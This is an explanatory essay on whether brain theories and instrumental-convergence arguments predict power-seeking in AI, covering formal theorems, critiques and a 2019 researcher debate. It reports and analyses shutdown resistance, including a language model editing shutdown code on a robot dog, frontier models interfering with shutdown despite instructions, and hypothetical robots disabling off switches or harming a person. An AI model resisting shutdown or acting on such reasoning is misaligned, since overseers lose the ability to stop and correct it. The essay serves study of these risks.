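# Whether neuroscience theories of agency predict power-seeking in artificial systems

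## Power-seeking and three theories of the brain

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many different ends, including by staying in operation and acquiring resources. Some AI safety researchers expect it from almost any capable AI agent, whatever task its makers gave it. Others reply that this expectation attributes to machines a trait peculiar to animals, which evolved to stay alive and have bodies to maintain. Both sides make claims about how agents work and where their motives come from, which neuroscientists also have theories about. The question here is whether any of three such theories (predictive processing, active inference and global workspace theory) gives a reason to expect power-seeking from artificial systems.

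A hypothetical office robot delivers the day's post. It has nine letters left when the caretaker comes to switch it off for the night. The robot turns down a side corridor, out of reach, and keeps delivering. Why might it do that?

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a real case of roughly this kind. The researchers gave a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room containing a button that would shut the dog down. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by editing the code that handled it. It did this in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown made this rarer, but it still happened in simulation.

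### A drive to survive, or a step in the plan

The office robot may have a built-in drive to survive. A built-in drive, such as hunger or fear of death, is a tendency to want something for its own sake, rather than because the agent has worked out that it serves another goal. Or the robot may have no such drive and may have worked out that it can't deliver letters in standby. Staying on is then a step in its delivery plan, like calling the lift.

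The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Scientific American*'s *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that a robot instructed only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. Survival is a means to fetching the coffee, so nobody has to program that incentive in. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro makes the same point about a chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). If the robot's goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it cannot play while off.

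Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used "drives" for tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including pursuing survival as a means to other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected that the word suggests a psychological tug that willpower may or may not resist. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would normally call that a drive. It is clearer to use "drive" only for built-in tendencies.

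A change of circumstances can distinguish a drive to stay on from staying on as a means to an end. Suppose the caretaker tells the robot that a second robot will deliver the last nine letters at six. If the robot was staying on only to deliver the letters, it no longer has a reason to dodge. If it has a drive to stay on, the news makes no difference. Bostrom similarly argues that a software agent that can easily copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular running copy. Survival as a means also requires reasoning that a frightened animal doesn't need. *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, notes that the argument assumes an agent able to connect its being off with the coffee not arriving. It adds that the argument holds only by default, so designers may be able to block it.

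Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports tests in a setting where Palisade had reported resistance to shutdown. A model works through a list of maths problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will trigger its shutdown. The paper traces the resistance of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job. The resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. In another variant, which the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) highlights in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the researchers told models that a more capable system would replace them and that they would cease to exist. Resistance disappeared there too, although a fear of deletion should have increased it.

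That is decent evidence against a drive, but only in three models and one setting. Results elsewhere are more mixed. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. Even a rate that high does not by itself indicate a drive, because a model that ranks its task above the instruction might behave the same way.

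A machine could have a built-in drive without having evolved one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions that people might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself, either because they would be happy to see it replace humanity or because they want something more human-like to interact with. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) raises the possibility that a system might come to value power for its own sake without anyone intending it, if gaining power went along with good performance during training.

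### Agents, goals and power

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, using some model of its surroundings. Christian Tarsney uses the term similarly in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. Carlsmith likewise requires an agent to plan using a model. By that standard, agents include MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess and uses it to plan its moves, but not thermostats.

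Writers on active inference often define agents more broadly. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) defines an agent as an entity distinct from its environment that perceives and acts with purpose, and applies the theory to everything from single cells following chemical traces to human psychology. Because this definition covers both bacteria and planners, an argument or result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

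An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. The office robot's final goal is to get the post delivered. A charged battery and access to the lift are instrumental goals, and staying switched on may be one too.

Agents often have several final goals, which complicates the coffee argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of money. It is useful for many purposes, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Similarly, a robot whose goals include doing what the caretaker asks might stop when told to, even with letters still to deliver.

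Carlsmith defines power as whatever tends to be useful to many different agents with many different aims in a particular environment. One can think of power as having more options, and Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading label than "power-seeking". Self-preservation counts as power-seeking because, as Tarsney puts it, an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it is alive and loses all of it when it dies.

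What else counts as power depends on the environment. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding one only for seeing its opponents and the other only for staying out of sight. The agents still learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps, which Carlsmith observes were the resources in that environment. Outside the simulation, money, computing power and infrastructure can be such resources.

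Much power-seeking in this sense is harmless, such as the robot recharging its battery. Thorstad stresses that the degree matters. Most people want to be paid, far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody seeks total control over humanity. An argument that AI will bring about a catastrophe requires evidence that AI agents would seek that much power, and evidence that they would want to recharge is not enough.

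Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. Bostrom gave it a standard formulation, and others have since tried to prove versions of it mathematically, though whether they succeeded is disputed. The thesis concerns goals and the means to them, and does not depend on how a brain works.

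### Three theories of the brain

Brains are still the best-studied general-purpose agents. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways brain research might make AI safer, starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents capable of general intelligence. It also notes that animals explore and exploit their environments while preserving themselves. Capable agency and self-preservation therefore occur together in nature, and a theory of the brain might help to show whether one can exist without the other.

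Predictive processing is the theory that brains perceive and act by predicting their inputs and reducing prediction error, the mismatch between predicted and actual input. The predictions come from a generative model, an internal model of what the system will observe given the hidden causes it assumes. Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020), in *Losing Ourselves*, give the example of someone who hears a downstairs window creak. A burglar would explain the sound, but how likely that explanation is depends partly on how much crime there is in the neighbourhood. The brain can reduce prediction error by revising its model to fit the world or by changing the world to fit its model. A robot that expected an open door but finds it shut could correct its map or open the door.

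Active inference extends this to planning. Some authors use the name for any action that reduces prediction error, but it also refers to a fuller theory, and a family of algorithms, in which an agent chooses actions it expects to produce the preferred observations specified in its model. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the plan by its expected free energy, which combines distance from preferred outcomes with remaining uncertainty. A plan can therefore score well by leading to a preferred outcome, by teaching the agent something useful, or both. Murray-Smith and colleagues quote a description in which the agent supposes that it has already achieved its goals and asks which actions would most probably have led there.

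According to Deane and colleagues, a living thing's preferences originate in the conditions that keep its body viable, such as a steady temperature and blood sugar level. An organism then acquires further goals, including social ones, that help it maintain those conditions. In a machine, a designer can specify the preferences directly. The office robot's designer could give it a preference for the post being delivered and leave out any preference for being on. A broader claim, the free energy principle, underlies active inference. It holds that one can describe anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as minimising a bound on surprise. It is harder to say whether this principle makes survival a goal even for a robot whose designer left it out.

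Global workspace theory concerns how information moves between processes. The psychologist Bernard Baars compared the mind to a theatre. In the version given in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), specialised processes for vision, memory, language and movement sit in a dark audience, working in parallel, and their contents compete for a small lit stage. The stage is the global workspace, a limited-capacity store that broadcasts its contents to many specialised processes at once. In the office robot, a vision process might register the caretaker's hand moving towards the switch. If that information reached the workspace, the planning, memory and speech processes would all receive it.

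Global workspace theory is mainly a theory of conscious access, the step by which information becomes available for wide use in thought, action and speech. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) presents broadcast as the event the theory associates with conscious access. How a system comes to have one goal rather than another is a separate question. Engineers have built agents around a workspace, and *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) names two, the Unified Mind Model and Global Workspace Agents, but sharing information widely does not by itself give a system anything to pursue. Readers therefore have to infer how the theory bears on goals, for example by asking whether broadcast would make an agent better at recognizing that being switched off would leave its nine remaining letters undelivered.

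### What "predict" can mean

Whether these theories predict power-seeking depends partly on what "predict" means. A theory can entail the behaviour, imply that it is more likely, or merely be able to describe it afterwards. These meanings are easy to confuse, and each requires different evidence. All three are distinct from the brain's own predictions about what it will see and feel next.

Entailment is the most demanding. If a theory entails resistance to shutdown, every robot that fits the theory will dodge the caretaker, and a single such robot that waits quietly is enough to refute the entailment. Carlsmith makes a weaker claim for instrumental convergence, which he treats as empirical rather than conceptual. A system could plan strategically toward a bad objective without ever considering plans that involve gaining power.

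If a theory says only that resistance is more likely, an occasional robot that doesn't resist would not refute it. Testing the theory requires checking whether robots that fit it resist more often than otherwise similar robots that don't. Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence is a theory of this kind. It infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means are useful for a wide range of goals. Thorstad objects to this inference because what would help with a goal and what an agent will do are separate questions, as the unrobbed bank illustrates. Tarsney finds an element of truth in the thesis but doubts how much it can predict, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power,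 a chance the office robot plainly lacks.

Describing the robot's behaviour afterwards is much easier than predicting it. If the robot dodged, an analyst could write down an active inference model in which it preferred to see letters on desks, and the detour would come out as the best plan. If it stopped, the analyst could instead give it a preference for doing as the caretaker asks, and that model would fit equally well. Murray-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that active inference is not itself a model, and that a modeller has to specify many components to get a concrete one. They also distinguish between modelling a user as an active inference agent and building a system that runs on active inference. In such a system the preferences are already in the code, so an engineer could inspect them and say what the robot is likely to do before the caretaker reaches the switch.

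## The case that almost any goal gives a reason to survive

Proponents of instrumental convergence accept the sceptics' point that a machine may have no fear of death. Bostrom would expect an intelligent alien to have motives concerning food, injury or offspring, because it evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Knowing that a machine is intelligent is therefore little help in working out what it wants, but proponents of instrumental convergence still try to predict some of its behaviour.

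Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will by default tend to protect themselves, improve themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. The paper therefore rejects the assumption that "AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless." A robot with the harmless goal of playing chess needs computing power to run its algorithms, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so acquiring both would become a subgoal. The robot might also make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one mattered less. It would usually still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to chess than of anyone else's.

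Bostrom first claims that certain means are useful across many different goals and circumstances, in that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". He then infers that these means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Survival is one such means, as the coffee and chess robots illustrate. Keeping the same goal is another. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to resist changes to that goal.

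The second claim doesn't follow from the first, as Thorstad's bank example illustrated. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow similarly points out that a billion dollars would help with many of a person's ends, yet few people try to become billionaires, because trying takes a great deal of time and will probably fail. Whether a means is worth pursuing depends on how much time and effort it takes, how likely it is to succeed and what else the agent could do instead. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would delay the delivery.

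One reply is that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because delay and the risk of failure are drawbacks for a great many goals, and greater ability reduces both.

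### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell's coffee robot, which he defended in a 2019 exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, shows how the downsides of self-protection affect the decision to pursue it. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else matters to it. There is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch it off first. It can rule this out by disabling its switch, but the delay would reduce the value of the delivery by 0.01.

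If the robot leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee with probability 0.9, which is worth 0.90. If it disables the switch, it is certain to deliver, which is worth 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. It does better by disabling the switch, although survival is not part of its goal.

The margin is 0.09, so a penalty above 0.09 for tampering reverses the choice. Other changes to the example reverse it too:

| Case | Leave the switch | Disable it |
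|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| With a further penalty of 0.10 for tampering | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Chance of being switched off is only 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| People switch it off only when they no longer want coffee, and unwanted coffee is worth 0 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

In the last case the robot gains nothing by staying on when someone reaches for the switch, because the coffee it would deliver is worthless. The original calculation assumes that the coffee is worth the same to the robot whether or not people want the robot to stop.

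In general, the robot disables the switch if the chance of being switched off, multiplied by the value it would then lose, exceeds the total value it gives up by disabling the switch. In the second and third rows of the table, staying on would still be useful, but the robot would give up more than it gained by securing it. A designer can add a penalty for disabling the switch, but the penalty has to grow with the stakes. If the task were worth 1,000, the margin would be 99.99, and a penalty of 0.10 would make no practical difference. The penalty also has to cover every way of staying on. A penalty for touching the switch would not deter the office robot from avoiding shutdown by going down a side corridor. The reason to stay on may also be temporary, because a robot whose only goal is to deliver one cup has no reason to survive once the cup is on the desk.

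### Counting the goals that favour staying on

The coffee calculation covers a single goal. A claim about almost any goal requires a way to compare the goals that favour staying on with those that don't. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides one. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward. Turner and colleagues held the environment fixed and asked which actions are optimal as the reward function varies.

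Suppose the office robot must choose whether to spend the rest of time switched off, or switched on in the post room, the lobby or the canteen. The reward for each of these four outcomes is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the robot's goal is the highest average reward in the long run. Its optimal policy is therefore to go wherever the reward is highest. Each outcome has a one in four chance of being the best, and the robot is on in three of them, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of reward functions.

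Counting gives the same figure. Any four different rewards, say 3, 2, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give the highest reward to being off, and the other 18 give it to one of the rooms. Turner and colleagues call a full set of assignments like this an orbit.

Turner and colleagues' proof starts with any reward function that makes being off the best outcome and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for the post room, which makes the post room best. Each function that favours being off has a different partner that favours staying on, so the functions that favour being off can never be in the majority. When they write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that within every orbit, at least as many reassignments favour the action as favour its rival. The theorem therefore guarantees only a tie or better. The figure of three quarters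 comes from having three rooms, and with 99 rooms it would be 99%.

The swap works in general only if the long-run destinations on one side include a relabelled copy of those on the other. A permanent off state is a single destination, so almost any alternative meets this condition. The same reasoning applies to any other single destination, such as one spot in the lobby, but the robot can pause there and move on. It can't leave a permanent off state, so if its best destination is elsewhere, it must avoid the off state completely. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, in which a ghost ends the game by catching the player. If the maze and ghosts stay the same but an arbitrary reward function replaces the scoring system, avoiding the nearest ghost still tends to be optimal, because thousands of other long-run outcomes remain possible if the player isn't caught.

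The theorem also concerns power. Turner and colleagues define it as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A corridor leading to the three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Staying on therefore gives the robot more power, as well as being optimal for more goals.

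The action that leads to more power is not always the one that is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because going through the more powerful state is a detour for most of them. So it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power.

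The result depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that all three rooms lie beyond the corridor. If γ is 0, the robot considers only the next state and compares being off with being in the corridor. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the bias towards staying on disappears.

### Random desires and later choices

Gallow also imagines an agent with randomly selected desires, but reaches a seemingly opposite result. Gallow assumes that an observer expects the agent to be equally satisfied with every possible world, considers unusually high and unusually low satisfaction equally likely, and can't infer the agent's satisfaction with one world from its satisfaction with another. In any one-off choice between two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is survival and the other is destruction.

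The two results are compatible because they describe different choices. The office robot compares being off with the best of three rooms, since it can decide later which room to enter. If staying on led only to the lobby, the robot would be equally likely to prefer the lobby or being off. Gallow finds the same effect in choices that unfold over time. Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for many days. Today's prize has an even chance of beating any particular later prize, but far less than an even chance of beating them all, so an agent with random desires will probably wait. In these models, agents tend to favour survival because it gives them further choices.

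Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that a bias towards further choices is not quite a bias towards survival. An agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play a round with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. The two biases differ here because the safe option preserves the agent's life but leaves it no further choices. An off switch ends both the agent's operation and its later choices, so in ordinary cases of shutdown both biases favour avoiding it.

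Gallow found two other biases, one of which favours options that leave less to chance. The more predictable an option's outcome, the more its value varies from one set of desires to another, and so the more often it is the best option. The effect can be modest. In one example with three options, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias need not favour survival, because the future may be harder to predict with a novel and disruptive agent in it than without one.

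The other bias favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can either change its desires, after which it will certainly choose prize A, or keep them and choose between A and B. If it keeps them, it gets whichever prize it now prefers. If it might also care about the change itself, there are three possible results to compare: A with changed desires, A with present desires, and B with present desires. When the values of all three are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its present desires is the better option two times in three. Developers may want to switch a system off to retrain it, and Gallow accepts that such an agent might resist shutdown to keep its present desires.

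Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but their theorem doesn't establish it. The formal case for instrumental convergence is therefore stronger for avoiding shutdown than for gathering resources.

### How far power can rank an agent's options

In the office example, one option clearly gives the robot more power, but real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney investigates how much one can still predict, using a framework that assumes less about goals. An agent moves through a decision tree that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan produces a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for those outcomes, and the agent chooses the plan whose lottery has the highest expected value according to its own goals.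 An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

Nobody knows the agent's goals, so Tarsney treats them as random, subject to three conditions. The probabilities must not favour one outcome over another, must not rule out any range of goals, and must give no weight to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. There are several ways to define a "larger" set, and they support predictions of different strength:

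| A situation gives more power if its lotteries include... | Given a choice between the two, a random agent picks it... |
|---|---|
| all those of the other situation, and more | more often than not |
| all those of the other situation, with room to spare in every direction | with probability 1 |
| a relabelled copy of those in the other situation, and more | at least half the time |
| a relabelled copy of those in the other situation, with room to spare in every direction | more often than not |

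"Room to spare" means that the agent can take any lottery available in the other situation and shift its probabilities slightly in any direction. Every agent that isn't indifferent prefers some outcome to another, so it can always use this freedom to do a little better. Without room to spare, the extra options may appeal only to agents that would have chosen the situation that offers them anyway, which is why the third definition guarantees only even odds.

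Survival does well by these definitions. Tarsney observes that a destroyed agent has only one lottery available, the one that results from doing nothing, and that a surviving agent could also do nothing. A surviving agent therefore has every lottery that a destroyed one has, and usually more. Tarsney acknowledges that this takes some idealisation, and it is doubtful that a surviving agent can get the same lottery by doing nothing when people want it off. A robot that hides from its caretaker and then sits idle has not produced the same result as one that let the caretaker switch it off, because it has disobeyed and the caretaker is still looking for it. If the robot's goals give weight to those differences, being switched off leads to a relevantly different lottery that it can't get by staying on.

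Tarsney considers the case for resources more tenuous. Money or computing power would have to help with every possible goal to expand an agent's options in every direction, and real resources only approximate this.

Tarsney then proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict, for all random agents, which option they are more likely to choose. In a small version of the proof, there are four outcomes, and an agent can have either a veto or a boost. With the veto, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3. With the boost, it raises one outcome's probability to 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6.

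An agent that is content with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth should take the veto, which guarantees it an acceptable result, while the boost gives it one with probability 5/6. An agent that wants exactly one outcome and is indifferent among the other three should take the boost, which gives it what it wants with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which choice is more likely depends on whether agents tend to accept most outcomes or only a few. The three conditions on random goals don't determine this, so predicting the choice requires some knowledge of what the agent wants.

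The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome at will. An agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so no other situation can be better for it, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because slightly reducing the probability with which an agent can bring about each outcome makes only a small difference to expected value. An agent with a good chance of gaining such power may therefore accept considerable losses or risks to get it, unless it already expects a good result or the attempt would involve very large losses.

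The prediction therefore depends on the world as well as the agent. If many agents keep one another in check and bids for power usually fail, instrumental convergence may predict little. Whether any AI system will ever be able to overpower every rival is a separate question.

One agent can also have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could have any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

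### From random goals to trained systems

Developers don't draw a system's goals at random, and Thorstad argues that this greatly weakens the counting argument. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would have led it to act otherwise. For example, a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it makes the person hardly any more likely to commit a crime.

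Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They count every reassignment equally, but note that some may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that specifying one without bad incentives may still be hard.

Suppose, for example, that training gives 90% of office robots a goal that ranks being off highest whenever the caretaker asks them to switch off, and gives the other 10% random goals over the four outcomes. Three quarters of that 10%, or 7.5% of all the robots, would do better by staying on. The theorem supports the three quarters but not the 90%, which affects the result far more. Whether 7.5% is tolerable depends on what the robots could do. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

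Thorstad uses an example called Dreamland to challenge the way the theorem counts outcomes. He replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless internal states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If the office example had a Dreamland of 12 such states alongside its three rooms, the best of the 15 would be in Dreamland for 80% of reward functions. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers could make AI agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, and neither is the number of rooms.

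The best reply is to drop the counting argument and consider a specific goal, such as putting coffee on a desk. A robot can't achieve that goal by counting sheep in Dreamland, however many ways there are to count them. Dreamland is as bad for its goal as being switched off, so the reasoning that favoured disabling the switch also favours staying out of Dreamland. This reply preserves the argument for goals that concern the outside world and require the agent's continued work. But it replaces a claim about most possible goals with a claim about the goals that training produces, which can't be determined from the theorem.

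Thorstad also objects that the theorem concerns the wrong step in the case for catastrophe, because it is about avoiding shutdown rather than seeking extreme power. Resistance to shutdown would make a dangerous agent harder to stop, but it doesn't show that the agent is dangerous. This is a fair criticism of arguments that move straight from the theorem to catastrophe, but it has less force against the narrower claim that many goals give an agent reason to stay in operation.

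The informal argument for catastrophe holds that training will produce agents whose goals differ from what people want, and that such agents would disempower humanity if they could. Thorstad replies that small differences in goals are not enough to make a system dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. To be a threat, a misaligned system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so highly that the harm hardly counted.

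Training does go wrong in smaller ways. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but when they moved it to a setting with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that this was a very simple system, and expects models trained on most areas of human knowledge to make fewer such mistakes. As an illustration, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

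That exchange is good evidence that the model could recognise the harm, but weak evidence about how it would act as an agent with a task to finish. Some models interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, which is a reason not to assume that a model that recognises a harm will avoid causing it. Their behaviour is still far from the extreme indifference to human interests that the argument for catastrophe requires.

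The theorems also assume a more capable agent than training usually produces. An optimal policy makes the best possible use of the environment, including opportunities that no real system would find. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, in which some policy chooses the winning ticket but nobody would conclude that the player has the power to win. They therefore also define power relative to the policies that an agent knows how to carry out. By this measure, an agent may have more power in a place with a few options it can find than in one with many it can't. An office robot that has never discovered the side corridor gains nothing from it, and may wait for the caretaker even if escaping would serve its goal better. Further training could lead the robot to find the corridor and escape, without changing its goal.

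## The case that survival drives come from evolution, not intelligence

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that animals have both intelligence and a survival drive only because each helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Machines have no such ancestors, so Zador and LeCun see no reason why an intelligent machine should want to survive or to dominate anyone.

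Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. By this definition, intelligence provides the means, and the goal must come from elsewhere. In animals it came from natural selection, because creatures with no instinct to survive left fewer descendants. Intelligence helped them survive, as horns and claws did, but none of these creates a desire to dominate. They think people confuse intelligence with that desire because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank.

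The argument is strongest as a warning about evidence from animals. Every animal is a product of natural selection, so studying animals can't show whether intelligence would lead to self-preservation without natural selection. Self-preservation does require very little intelligence, since even the simplest animals have survival instincts. A machine could be the first example of intelligence without a drive to preserve itself.

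Zador and LeCun also compare species. Elephants and orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females don't seek dominance, although competing males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

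This comparison separates intelligence from the drive for dominance, but not from the drives to survive and find resources. A female orangutan with no interest in ruling other orangutans still looks for fruit and avoids predators. The comparison also fits a rival explanation, that animals seek power where it is useful to them. Male elephants fight because winning gets them mates, though this behavior presumably comes from natural selection rather than the elephants' own reasoning about the benefit.

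The evolutionary argument also doesn't show that natural selection is the only source of self-preservation. The coffee robot's goal gives it a reason to stay on, even though the robot never evolved.

### A map without motives

The computer engineer and brain researcher Jeff Hawkins gives an anatomical version of the argument in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). Hawkins distinguishes the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the human brain, about 2.5 mm thick, from the older parts beneath it. The neocortex learns a model of the world, which Hawkins compares to a map. The map can show how to reach a place, but the desire to go there comes from the older parts of the brain.

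Hawkins imagines a conversation between the older areas of the brain and the neocortex. The older areas report hunger, and the neocortex replies that it knows two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them, but the older areas associate tigers with danger and release chemicals that turn it away from the field. An engineer who copied only the neocortex would get the knowledge of both routes without the hunger or the fear. Hawkins therefore thinks that a machine would copy itself, or ignore new instructions, only if its designers deliberately built it to do so.

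Many neuroscientists reject this division into an old brain and a new one. Birds and reptiles have a closely related structure, the pallium, so the neocortex is not wholly new to mammals. The thalamus and cerebellum, which Hawkins counts as old, also expanded greatly in humans, and several "old" regions take part in thinking.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a version of the split that doesn't depend on age. In the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised in January 2026), he groups together the parts of the brain that learn from scratch, which start with random settings or an empty memory and become useful only through experience. This learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and sends the signals that train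 the learning subsystem.

An essay in Asterisk on Byrnes's work describes some evidence for his theory. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That makes sense if those regions contain many specialised innate circuits, while the learning regions repeat a more general design. But the essay also says the details of the theory are far from validated.

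The essay also explains that evolution couldn't simply have rewarded survival, because an animal that failed to earn the reward would be dead and unable to learn from it. Evolution instead made food, warmth, play and company rewarding, which tends to keep animals alive. The survival instinct is therefore largely a collection of more specific built-in drives. This supports Zador and LeCun's argument, because a machine without those drives would lack most of what makes an animal try to stay alive. But people can also want to live because they have children to raise or a book to finish, and a machine with unfinished work could have a similar reason to keep running.

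### The 2019 exchange

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where several AI researchers debated it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell replied with a version of the coffee robot whose only goal is to get coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off that person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person would intervene. Russell stressed that the robot needed no hatred or desire for power to press it.

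Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun answered that the robot would stop trying to preserve itself once it had brought the coffee, so people could turn it off then. He added that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, which are parts of the objective that discourage harmful behaviour. He said designers would also keep a way to add new terms later. If all this failed, he argued, people could attack the machine physically or build a specialised machine to neutralise it.

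Zador questioned whether attacking people was the robot's best plan. A robot that wasn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful one could do something else, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could switch off. Zador was right that a reason to stay on isn't necessarily a reason to kill anyone, but the robot in his force field example still has an incentive to stay on.

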